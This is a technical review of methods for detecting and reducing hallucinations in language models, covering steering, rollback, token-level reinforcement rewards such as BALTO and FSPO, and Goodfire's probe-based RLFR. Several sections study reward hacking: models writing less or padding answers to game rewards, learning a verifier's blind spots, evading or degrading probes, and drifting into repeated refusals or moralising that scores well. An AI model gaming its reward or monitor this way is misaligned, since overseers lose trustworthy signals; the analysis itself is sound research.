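| Policy | Claims rewritten | Claims replaced with source text | Claims dropped | Claims kept, of all 7,926 |
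|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 3,014 | 62% |
| Replace with source text if possible | 0 | 766 | 2,248 | 72% |
| Rewrite, otherwise replace if possible | 913 | 459 | 1,642 | 79% |

Even the most flexible policy dropped more than half of the claims marked for repair. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, but only 913 passed the final check. These counts don't measure how much of the surviving text is true. If most of a detector's flags are false alarms, removing the flagged claims deletes more correct claims than wrong ones.

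### Steering with a model trained to make mistakes

A system can also steer the model without a source, by changing its token probabilities or its hidden states. The Sing Team's medical system in *SingProbe Technical Report* changes the probabilities. When its probe detects a risk, the system runs a second copy of the 100-billion-parameter medical model. The team trained adapters in this copy to produce errors such as wrong doses, unsuitable drugs and advice that is unsafe for a particular group of patients. The system then applies the contrastive formula, with the error-prone copy in place of the distorted input:

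new logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × error-prone logit.

Suppose the normal model gives a wrong dose a logit of 2.0 and the right dose 1.5, while the error-prone copy gives them logits of 3.0 and 1.0. With α = 2, the new logits are 0 for the wrong dose and 2.5 for the right one. If these are the only options, the probability of the right dose rises from 38% to 92%. The system considers only the normal model's 50 or 100 most likely tokens, so the error-prone copy can't introduce an implausible word.

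The team compared answers to the same medical questions with and without the intervention. A judge classed each answer as safe, wrong or uncertain.

| Change | Intervention until risk passes | Intervention limited to 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to safe or uncertain | 25.0% of wrong answers | 24.3% |
| Wrong to safe | 12.6% of wrong answers | 11.7% |
| Safe to wrong or uncertain | 1.8% of safe answers | 2.5% |

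About half of the apparent improvement consists of answers that became uncertain. Because most answers from a good model are safe, even a low rate of harm to safe answers can outweigh the repairs. If we count only answers that were initially safe or wrong, the longer intervention spoils more answers than it fully repairs when fewer than about 13% of them are wrong. For the 64-token version, the threshold is about 18%.

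Running both copies throughout the answer raised the average response time from 37 to 61 seconds. The team estimates 39 seconds for the 64-token version. Applying the correction constantly also lowered the score on a mathematics competition from 66.7 to 60.0. The selective version never switched on in that competition, so its score stayed at 66.7.

The team also used the probe to choose among continuations, but only to filter out unsafe content. The model wrote 24 continuations of 64 tokens from each of 16 harmless openings. Discarding the half with the highest risk scores reduced the share of unsafe completions from about 76% to 53%. The same method could select factual continuations, but only when the model sometimes writes the right fact. If the model assigns high probability to a wrong date, all 24 continuations could contain it.

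### Why a detector's direction may not correct the model

Moving a model's hidden state along a direction that a probe uses to separate true answers from false ones does not necessarily correct the model. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Just before the model started its answer to a trivia question, they added the difference between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to one layer, at three positive and three negative strengths. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

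For Qwen 2.5 7B, this means no corrections among roughly 180 wrong answers, so the true correction rate at any one strength is probably below 2%. But the probes were weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and the researchers changed only one layer at one position. The similar shift in *HACK* did correct some errors, mostly when the model had learned the right answer.

Low rates are likely because one vector, the same for every question, can encode "this answer is probably wrong" but can't supply a missing fact such as "the year is 1934". It might help a model retrieve an answer that it has learned, or make it refuse, as the entity features in Gemma did.

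In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had Qwen 2.5 1.5B complete 61 prompts 20 times each, and 27 of them produced both correct and hallucinated answers. For eight of these 27 prompts, Akarlar copied the hidden state at one layer from a correct answer into a hallucinated one, and the other way round. At the best layer for each direction, copying corrupted 87.5% of correct answers but repaired only 33.3% of hallucinated ones.

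Akarlar concludes that a model enters a hallucination easily and leaves it with difficulty. The repair result supports a modest version of this, since the 33.3% repair rate is higher than the 10.4% of answers that were correct when the model just tried again. However, the 10.4% figure also undermines the comparison between corruption and repair. About 90% of new attempts don't give the correct answer anyway, so corrupting 87.5% of correct answers may largely return the model to its usual behaviour on these prompts.

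The rates are also noisy. Each comes from 24 trials, and the two headline figures are the highest among 28 layers. The repair rate for the same layer and token position was 33.3% in one part of the study, 29.2% in another and 12.5% in a third.

### How far back to go

These results give some support for going back to a point before the error begins. In Akarlar's test, repair worked best at the first generated token, and its success rate fell to 12.5% by the third, about the same as trying again. Removing the wrong words also removes their influence on the rest of the text, while changing one hidden state may not.

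But going back is not enough by itself, because retrying from the start gave a correct answer only about one time in ten. Ten independent attempts at that rate would include at least one correct answer 67% of the time, but the system would still have to identify which answer was correct.

Restarting at the first token of an error can also be too late, even though *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* found the strongest signal there. In "won the Holst Prize", the labelled error starts at "Hol". If the system goes back only that far, the text still reads "won the", so the model still has to name a prize. Going back further, to the end of "joined Nordkem in 1958", would let it leave the prize out. For a wrong birth year, going back to just before the year is enough.

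For long factual answers, the most promising procedure is to pause at the end of a clause, look up any entity the probe has flagged, and go back only if the evidence contradicts the clause. The model can then rewrite the clause with the evidence in its prompt. This keeps most false alarms from damaging correct text, but confident errors that the probe misses will remain in the text. A system that shows text as the model writes it would have to hold back the current clause, or readers would see words disappear.

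## Token-level hallucination labels as training rewards

Stopping or rewriting an answer doesn't make the generator less likely to invent details next time, but training can. A labeller scores the generator's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The main design question is whether to score each answer as a whole or to reward and penalise individual words.

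### From scores to updates

Reinforcement learning trains a generator much as it trains a detector. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training program turns their rewards into advantages. The program then adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in that context and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. Clipping limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to about 20% in either direction.

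In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its reward exceeds the group's mean. The older proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from unfinished text. GRPO doesn't need a value model, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and often uses far more answers per prompt.

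Suppose a model writes eight biographies of Elna Marsk. Two contain no errors and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in the two error-free biographies has an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the other six has −0.58. If the only error in a biography is "1931", correct words such as "Aarhus" and "chemistry" are still penalised as much as the error.

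### One score for a whole answer

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having Qwen3-8B answer each financial question eight times from supplied documents. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight contained at least one hallucinated answer. At that average rate, about 389 acceptable tokens in a 400-token answer would get the same penalty as the 11 wrong ones.

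Much of this unfair penalty cancels out. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight biographies mention Aarhus, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly balance. A correct detail is penalized when it happens to appear mostly in answers that contain an error somewhere else. With eight samples, such coincidences are common and make training noisy.

A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so extra details appear more often in penalised answers even when the details are true. This effect doesn't cancel out, so writing less is an easy way to earn more reward.

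*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) nevertheless argues for a single score, on the grounds that an all-or-nothing reward is less noisy and simpler to design than a continuous one. Its system retrieves documents and gives an answer 1 if the evidence supports everything in it, and 0 otherwise. To keep the model from forgetting how to write good answers, the method adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty can limit the drift towards short answers, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write them.

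### Rewards for sentences and statements

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early alternative in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators marked errors in answers that a small model had written from supplied passages. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the factuality reward was +1 for each sentence without an error and −1 for each sentence with one. Two other reward models scored relevance and completeness.

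The program placed each sentence's factuality reward on its last token. PPO passes part of that reward back to earlier tokens through the value model, but not forward to later ones, so an error in the second sentence doesn't directly penalise the third. The resulting answers had a small overall advantage over those of a model trained on whole-answer preferences. Annotators preferred them in 30.5% of cases, considered them worse in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

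*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses smaller units. In its method, RLFH, the model being trained splits its own answer into short factual statements, checks them against Wikipedia and rates how informative each one is. The method rewards true statements and penalizes false or unverifiable ones, placing the reward or penalty on the token where the statement ends. The table gives the average share of correct statements across three tests, as judged by a larger model.

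| Reward given to | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Whole answers | 0.647 | 0.651 |
| Sentences | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| Statements | 0.686 | 0.668 |

Finer-grained rewards worked better on both models. With statement-level rewards, however, Qwen answered 59% of biography requests, down from 73%, and correct facts per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5. Some of its improvement may therefore come from declining requests about people it had little information on, which many users would welcome.

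### FSPO: reversing the advantage of a sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, brought sentence-level checks into GRPO. Their method, FSPO, is for reasoning models, which may reach a correct answer through false statements. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence and returns 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus the average of the sentence scores. GRPO turns this into an advantage A for the whole output, and FSPO then adjusts it sentence by sentence:

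| Advantage of the output | Supported sentence | Neutral sentence | Contradicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is positive | A | A | −A |
| A is negative | −A (now positive) | A | A |

A false sentence therefore gets a negative advantage even in a good output, and a true sentence gets a positive one even in a bad output. But the size of the advantage still depends on the output's overall score. The same false sentence gets −1.5 in an output with an advantage of 1.5 and only −0.1 in an output with an advantage of 0.1.

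After training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 48% to 83% on HaluEval, where the model has to recognise the correct answer. Li and Ng also found that FSPO beat plain GRPO on HaluEval throughout training, with outputs of similar length.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found a much smaller advantage for FSPO over GRPO in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, which compared the two methods on three other models. Averaged over three hallucination tests, FSPO scored 1.2 points above GRPO on one model, 0.3 below on another and 0.5 above on the third. The researchers were promoting their own method, which changes each reasoning step's advantage by up to 20% according to how well the step agrees with the other sampled outputs. Their method beat GRPO by 1.3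 to 1.6 points and needs no outside evidence. However, it took over 40% longer to train and can't identify an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### BALTO: equal totals of penalty and credit

BALTO sets each token's advantage directly from its label and doesn't use the answer's overall score. It is designed for answers based on a supplied source.

1. **Check the claims.** A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model extracts the factual claims from each sampled answer and compares them with the source.
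2. **Find the smallest wrong part.** In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", the wrong part may be only "11.4%". If the verifier can't isolate the error, BALTO marks the whole claim.
3. **Label the tokens.** Tokens in the wrong part are hallucinated, and tokens in supported claims are supported. Everything else is neutral, including the harmless words of a false claim.
4. **Assign the advantages.** If an answer has N⁻ hallucinated tokens and N⁺ supported ones, each hallucinated token gets −1, each supported token gets N⁻/N⁺, and each neutral token gets 0.

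If an answer has 4 hallucinated and 40 supported tokens, each hallucinated token gets a reward of −1 and each supported token gets 4/40 = +0.1, so the rewards sum to 4 × (−1) + 40 × 0.1 = 0. This is meant to move probability from unsupported to supported content without making the whole answer less likely.

The rule has some odd consequences. An answer without errors has no effect on training, because all its advantages are zero. Li and colleagues chose this so that the model couldn't gain by adding safe, redundant claims. A supported token also gets more credit when the answer contains more hallucinated tokens. With 40 supported tokens, each gets 0.025 if there is one hallucinated token and 0.5 if there are 20. Advantages exceed 1 when hallucinated tokens outnumber supported ones, although Li and colleagues describe them as always lying between −1 and 1. With 20 hallucinated and 5 supported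 tokens, each supported token gets +4. This would rarely matter for financial answers, but it could for short answers to obscure questions, where more than half of the tokens may be wrong.

### What the variance theorem assumes

Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's under certain conditions. Each token contributes a gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to change to make that token more likely. The theorem compares the sums of these gradients, multiplied by the advantages, for answers of a fixed length T. It assumes that all the token gradients have the same covariance matrix, apart from how strongly they correlate with one another, and that their average correlation isn't negative. BALTO then has the lower variance whenever

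4 × E[(N⁻)²] < T,

where E[(N⁻)²] is the average of the squared number of hallucinated tokens. If every answer had the same number, this would require N⁻ < √T/2. A 400-token answer could have at most 9 hallucinated tokens, but at the 2.77% average from the pilot it would have 11. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so BALTO may still have the lower variance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for such answers.

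The proof also leaves out clipping and the division by answer length, and it covers only the variation among answers with the same reward and labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A more basic problem is that lower variance doesn't in itself make the updates more accurate. Multiplying every advantage by 0.1 would cut the variance by 99%, but it would shrink the useful signal too. The same caution applies to their measurements on RAGTruth, where BALTO's average gradient was about a seventh to a tenth as large as those of the comparison methods.

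A second theorem covers the cases where almost every answer contains an error or almost none does. When almost every answer contains an error, GRPO provides little training signal, and a group in which all eight answers score 0 provides none. BALTO still provides a signal from the individual errors. When errors are rare, GRPO's penalty for each one grows without limit in theory as the model improves, but in a group of eight it can't exceed about 2.6, the value when seven answers are correct and one is wrong.

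### Results on three datasets

Li and colleagues tested BALTO on RAGTruth, ConFiQA and FinLLM-Eval. ConFiQA's sources contradict well-known facts, and FinLLM-Eval has the financial questions from the pilot. Faithfulness is the share of answers in which the verifier finds no unsupported claim. Informativeness is the share of answers with at least as many claims as an answer by the untrained model. The table gives both in percent for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues adapted FSPO to work on claims instead of sentences.

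| Training | ConFiQA, faithful | ConFiQA, informative | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | reference | 40.4 | reference | 34.6 | reference |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 92.8 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 | 95.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 | 97.3 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 59.4 | 82.0 |
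| BALTO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness on all three datasets, with both the larger model and the smaller Qwen3-4B. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, it beat the strongest other training method by an average of 3.1 points. The gain was 6.4 and 6.7 points in two cases and between 0.8 and 2.7 in the other four. GRPO with a proportional reward achieves most of the improvement over the untrained model. Asking the verifier for the exact wrong words adds only about 1% to training time.

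Li and colleagues also multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get a combined score. BALTO has the best combined score of the trained models, but with Qwen3-4B it scores below the untrained model, at 53.3 compared with 62.2 on RAGTruth and 37.3 compared with 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval. The untrained model gets 100% for informativeness by definition, because its own answer is the reference, so its higher combined score isn't good evidence that training made the model worse. If ties were rare, a second sample from the untrained model would match or exceed the first only somewhat more than half the time. BALTO's informativeness of 57.9% for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions may therefore reflect little or no shortening, while the 23.3% for all-or-nothing GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model almost certainly reflects a lot. Informativeness also counts false claims, so removing one can lower it.

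### Shorter answers and padding

The ablations show what happens when penalty and credit are out of balance. Each row changes only the advantage of supported tokens in Qwen3-8B.

| Advantage of a supported token | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N⁻/N⁺ (BALTO) | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| 0, penalties only | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
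| Always 0.3 | 56.0 | 81.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Always 1 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |
| Half of N⁻/N⁺ | not tested | not tested | 87.5 | 43.4 |
| Twice N⁻/N⁺ | not tested | not tested | 90.2 | 54.1 |

If the reward only penalizes hallucinated tokens, the model makes fewer claims, since leaving a fact out is the safest way to avoid a penalty. Adding a fixed bonus for each supported token leads it to make more claims and more mistakes. If an answer has 4 hallucinated and 40 supported tokens, a bonus of 1 per supported token adds 40 to the reward, while the penalties subtract only 4. Padding an answer with safe facts can therefore far outweigh the penalties for its errors.

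This probably explains FSPO's results too. Most claims in a bad answer are supported, and FSPO reverses their negative advantage, so most factual tokens get a positive advantage in both good and bad answers. This is close to giving every supported claim a bonus. FSPO's scores on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval resemble those of the fixed bonus of 1.

Li and colleagues treat the fixed bonus as a stand-in for RLFH, but it leaves out RLFH's safeguard against extreme lengths. RLFH adds a reward that grows with the logarithm of a sentence's informativeness. With natural logarithms and no other constants, going from one important statement to two adds 0.69, while going from five to six adds 0.18. A very short answer therefore misses much of the reward, and padding soon adds little to it.

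Other designs counter padding with a separate reward. When Wu and colleagues removed their relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, because the model copied long stretches of the passages. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with a reward for general quality. Such rewards have to prevent failures like one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). A model trained with a heavy weight on detail made 88% more factual claims than before, with precision 22 points higher, yet a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time. The problem would not have been visible from the two factuality measures alone. With rewards for factuality and relevance but none for detail, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time.

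### Learning the verifier's mistakes

A model trained on a verifier's labels can also learn what the verifier overlooks. In a human check of 90 answers, BALTO's verifier extracted 89% of the claims and caught 92% of the hallucinated ones, but about one in five of the claims it rejected was correct. A claim it doesn't extract isn't penalized, so training could teach the model to phrase errors in ways the verifier tends to miss. If the verifier rejected correct paraphrases, the model would instead learn to copy its source word for word.

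The verifier used in training also measured faithfulness in the tests. The 98.4% on RAGTruth is therefore the share of answers in which it found no error, and the true share of error-free answers could well be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.3% on the same measure, and the 8-billion-parameter model that beat it has probably adapted partly to the verifier. The comparison among trained models is fairer, because all the GRPO-based methods learned from this verifier.

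Independent measures mostly support BALTO. On ConFiQA, where a fixed rule compares answers with the reference, BALTO scored 80.2% and the next best method scored 74.4%. On a separate set of source-based conversations, BALTO raised word overlap with reference answers from 36.3% to 40.4%, while GRPO with a proportional reward reached 38.4%.

Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted BALTO's labels to measure the effect of labelling errors. When the labels missed 20% of the hallucinated tokens, faithfulness on the financial questions fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they marked 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, faithfulness fell to 76.5% and informativeness fell from 57.9% to 43.4%. They conclude that penalising supported tokens does more damage than missing hallucinated ones, but the second test also corrupts many more tokens. In the example with 4 hallucinated and 40 supported tokens,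 the first test removes about one correct penalty, while the second adds eight wrong ones, so two thirds of the penalised tokens are actually supported.

That danger is still realistic, because supported tokens also greatly outnumber hallucinated ones in practice. The web-search labeller of Obeso and colleagues wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct entities in their planted-error test, which is close to the more damaging condition. Their labels may be good enough to train a detector but too noisy to use directly as penalties. Precise boundaries also matter. When BALTO penalised the whole false claim instead of the smallest wrong part, faithfulness fell to 82.4% and informativeness to 46.8%.

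### Rewards without span labels

A training program can also estimate which tokens are responsible for an error. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes running the model over its finished answer twice, once with the verifier's information in the prompt and once without it. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two runs get most of the reward or penalty. In a database query with one wrong column, the penalty falls mainly on the column's name. The same approach might work for facts, since adding "born in 1934" to the prompt should change the prediction at "31" far more than at "Aarhus".

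Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, instead use a detector's output as one score for the whole answer. Their system has three parts, which rewrite the question, choose the evidence and write the answer. A small classifier reads the size of selected attention heads' outputs, averaged over the answer's tokens, and returns a risk H between 0 and 1. All three parts then receive the same reward:

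reward = α × (word overlap with the reference answer) − λ × H.

With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of RAGTruth answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 32.0% for the best competing system. The reduction was smaller with Llama 3 8B (from 30.3% to 24.7%) and Llama 2 13B (from 31.0% to 27.7%). The competing systems differ in more than the reward, so the attention score may not account for the whole difference. Removing the attention score lowered average F1 on the answers by 2.6 points, which shows that the score helped with correctness.

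The detector is weak, with an AUC of 0.76 at best on held-out answers from TruthfulQA, the only dataset it was trained on. A weak score can still improve a model because random mistakes tend to average out over many answers, but systematic mistakes do not. If the detector assigns low risk scores to cautious or very short answers, training will favour them whether or not they are more accurate.

Averaging also discards the location of the error. Jia and colleagues found that the attention outputs change near names and factual statements, but their reward can't penalise a wrong date more than the correct words around it. However, the method doesn't need a verifier to check every training answer against its source, so each reward takes much less computation.

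## Using a probe as the reward: the RLFR experiment

In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, combined detection, correction and training in one system. *Features as Rewards* calls the method RLFR, short for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. Two probes find false claims in Gemma 3 12B's long answers. The model then writes a short note on each claim, and two more probes score the notes. These scores are the main part of the reward, so training doesn't need a judge that searches the web for every note.

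With the whole system running, the number of unresolved hallucinations per answer fell by 58%. Training accounts for a little under half of that.

### From a flagged entity to a scored note

Gemma first wrote about 84,000 answers to LongFact++ prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million entities from some 77,000 of them (the others were dropped because of technical errors) and checked each entity twice by web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported. The rest were labeled "insufficient information", including entities on which the two checks disagreed. Goodfire counts only unsupported entities as hallucinated, whereas Obeso and colleagues also counted those with insufficient information. Goodfire's rule avoids treating true but obscure entities as hallucinations, but it also misses invented ones that nobody can check.

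The trained system works in four steps:

1. **Find the entity.** The localisation probe, a small four-layer transformer, predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it.
2. **Judge the entity.** The classification probe reads the hidden states of all the entity's tokens at two layers and returns the probability that the entity is hallucinated. The system flags it at 0.7 or above.
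3. **Write a note.** A separate prompt tells Gemma that a grader has flagged an entity in a student's answer. Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. **Score the note.** One probe estimates whether a correction succeeded, and another does the same for retractions. During training, both read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the note.

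If the system flagged "1931" in Elna Marsk's biography, a correction might read "actually, let me check that: she was born in 1934", while a retraction would withdraw the year without giving a new one.

The untrained model did this badly. Given 1.14 million hallucinated entities, it tried to correct 48%, defended 39% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged 69% of the retractions successful but only 15% of the corrections. Goodfire used these graded notes to train the two reward probes.

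### One reward for each note

The probes locate errors within the text, but the reward is a single number for a note of about 180 tokens. The words of the original answer get no reward.

| Note | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague, refers to the grading, or doesn't do what it announces | 0 |
| Correction | Probability of success from the correction probe, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
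| Correction that fails a stricter test of how specific it is | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (probability of success from the retraction probe − λ), with the bracket kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

The original Gemma judges whether a note is legible and specific. The lower reward for retractions is there because they are much easier to get right. The number λ adjusts this further, to keep retractions at about 40% of the notes:

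new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4).

If 70% of the notes are retractions, λ rises by 0.06. If λ was 0 before, this would lower the reward for a retraction with a 0.9 probability of success from 0.59 to 0.55.

The 32 notes that Gemma writes on each flagged entity form one group, as in GRPO. Training ran for 360 steps.

### Detection on prepared spans and on generated text

The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini supplied the entity boundaries. In use, it depends on boundaries from the localisation probe and reads the hidden states of the trained model rather than the original. At the 0.7 threshold, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.56 when the system inserted its notes into the answer, compared with 0.88 and 0.61 when it did not.

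This is much lower than the AUC of 0.94, but the 0.7 threshold is strict. The system raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer among roughly 50 entities that weren't hallucinated, a false positive rate of about 2%. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.94 implies a recall of about 55% at that rate. The probes therefore seem to work about as well on generated text as on prepared spans. A lower threshold would catch more errors, but the system would also dispute more true claims.

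### Where the 58% comes from

When the system inserts notes, it adds a note directly after the first flagged entity and has the model write the rest of the answer from there. It repeats this up to 30 times. Unlike stopping or rollback, this leaves the false claim in the text.

Averaged over 999 test prompts and three random seeds, the results per answer were:

| | Hallucinated entities per answer |
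|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, no notes inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, best of 32 notes inserted | 9.6 |
| Errors that a note corrected or retracted | −3.1 |
| True claims that a note wrongly disputed | +0.9 |
| Unresolved | 7.4 |

Of the 58 points, 10 come from the fall from 17.5 to 15.8, another 35 from the fall to 9.6, and a net 13 from the notes themselves. The number of false claims the model writes falls by 45%, which is the only improvement a reader who skipped the notes would see.

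Other versions of the system show how much each part matters. The table gives the reduction in hallucinations as a percentage of the original number.

| System | Model itself | Better text after inserted notes | Errors resolved by notes, net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, notes inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Model fine-tuned on the collected notes, notes inserted | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
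| RLFR, notes kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| RLFR, notes inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| RLFR, best of 32 notes inserted | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

The monitor and the inserted notes achieve 31 points without training, and RLFR adds 26. Choosing the best of 32 notes adds about one more. Fine-tuning is clearly weaker than RLFR, although Goodfire evaluated it with a single seed.

Inserting notes helps even when most of them fail to resolve the error. The untrained model resolved only about 21% of the errors it caught, yet insertion gained it 26 points in later text, compared with 35 for the trained model. The notes may prevent claims that would have built on the error, or an expression of doubt may make the model more careful in what follows. Inserting a stock sentence of doubt at random places would help to separate these explanations and would show how much the benefit depends on the detector.

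The model could also have reduced its errors by writing less. Without inserted notes, the number of entities per answer barely changed, from 63.6 before training to 63.4 after. With inserted notes, it fell to 59.1. That drop can't explain the whole improvement, because the answers contained 7.9 fewer false entities but only 4.5 fewer entities overall. However, the grader appears to have counted entities in the notes too, so the answer itself may have lost more content than these counts show.

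The 10 points from the model itself are the most surprising part, since training rewarded only the notes. Learning to write better notes evidently changed how the model writes its first draft. The relevant figure for anyone who wants a more factual model without a monitor is 10 points rather than 58%.

### What the notes look like to a reader

At the best setting, a reader would see about six notes per answer. About half of them would resolve a real error, since the precision is 0.85 and the notes resolve 58% of the errors caught (0.85 × 58% = 49%). The rest either fail to fix a real error or dispute a true claim. Most of the successful notes are retractions, and only about one false claim in eight is followed by the correct fact.

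Inserting notes repeatedly can also disrupt an answer. In one test, Gemma was describing the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. An early note correctly said that the case involved no raid on a logging operation. A later note wrongly said that the model didn't know the case, and the model then kept making statements about it and retracting them. Goodfire found this kind of behaviour in about 3% of answers. An earlier version sometimes looped because the probe fired again directly after a note. Adding line breaks stopped this.

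The trained model did about as well as the original on ten standard benchmarks, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. When Gemini compared the two models' answers with the inserted notes left out, it preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. That comparison doesn't show whether readers would like text that is repeatedly interrupted by notes.

### What the probes save

Goodfire estimates that the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064 with Gemini as the judge. This assumes one search for each of 32,768 notes per step, at $35 per thousand searches. Scoring the notes with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, or about $3,800, which is 90 times cheaper.

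The estimate for Gemini covers only search fees, which biases it low. But the comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Checking 5 million entities twice, ten at a time, takes about a million requests, and grading the notes took another 660,000. At one paid search per request, these would cost roughly $58,000. Including that cost would reduce the saving on a first run from 90 times to between five and six times. Later runs could reuse the probes, so the saving grows with the amount of training.

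Having Gemma judge its own notes was a cheaper option, but it worked poorly. Goodfire had the untrained model write 256 notes for each flagged entity and kept the best one. Notes chosen by the probes resolved 34% of the errors caught, compared with 22% when Gemma rated its own notes from 1 to 10. Gemma's hidden states evidently contain information about a note's quality that its ratings don't reflect. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on such ratings began to hallucinate more.

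### Did the model learn to please the probe?

A model could get a higher reward without becoming more accurate. It could change its hidden states so that the probe misreads them, or find wording that the probe scores too favorably.

The frozen copy rules out the first route, because the trained model's own hidden states never affect its reward. Goodfire also ran the reward probes on the trained model's hidden states to choose the best of 32 notes. These choices resolved 55% of the errors caught, the same share as choices based on the frozen copy. In its online summary of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The result shows that the probes were still usable after training. But RLFR never rewarded a change in hidden states, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

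Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire later tested that on other behaviours in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to give fewer harmful answers. When the training signal passed directly through a probe on the model's own hidden states, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama. When the reward came from a frozen copy, the AUC stayed at 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on Llama. Jia and colleagues also froze their attention-based detector and the underlying model, so that the reward wouldn't shift during training.

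Freezing doesn't block the second route. When Fel and colleagues kept training against the frozen copy, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still got low harmfulness scores. RLFR is better protected because its reward also requires notes to be legible and specific. It also trained for only 360 steps, and in a longer run the model might still have found wording that the probes score too highly.

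The risk is general. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) found that adding a nearly perfect correctness probe to the reward made a small arithmetic model's performance collapse.

The record of RLFR's training shows real learning and also some adaptation to the reward. These are averages over three seeds, without inserted notes:

| Training step | Caught errors corrected | Caught errors retracted | Hallucinations per answer | Wrongly flagged true claims maintained |
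|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17.5 | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 17.5 | 5% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 17.3 | 0.3% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 15.8 | 0% |

By step 60, the model was retracting claims far more often, which was easier than correcting them. It already used its notes to resolve as many errors as it would at the end of training, but its answers contained just as many hallucinations as before. In later steps, it replaced some retractions with corrections, and its answers became more accurate. This suggests that the limits on rewards for retractions were essential.

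The last column shows that training taught the model always to agree with the monitor. Before training, the model defended over a third of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, and afterwards it defended none. This happened because the model gets a reward for a valid correction or retraction but none for maintaining a claim, even when the claim is true.

This does limited damage while 85% of the flags are right. If the notes resolve 58% of real errors and dispute every true claim that was wrongly flagged, they do more good than harm only when precision is above about 63%. The same detector's precision could easily fall below that on a model that hallucinates less. It would be sensible to add a reward for correctly maintaining a claim.

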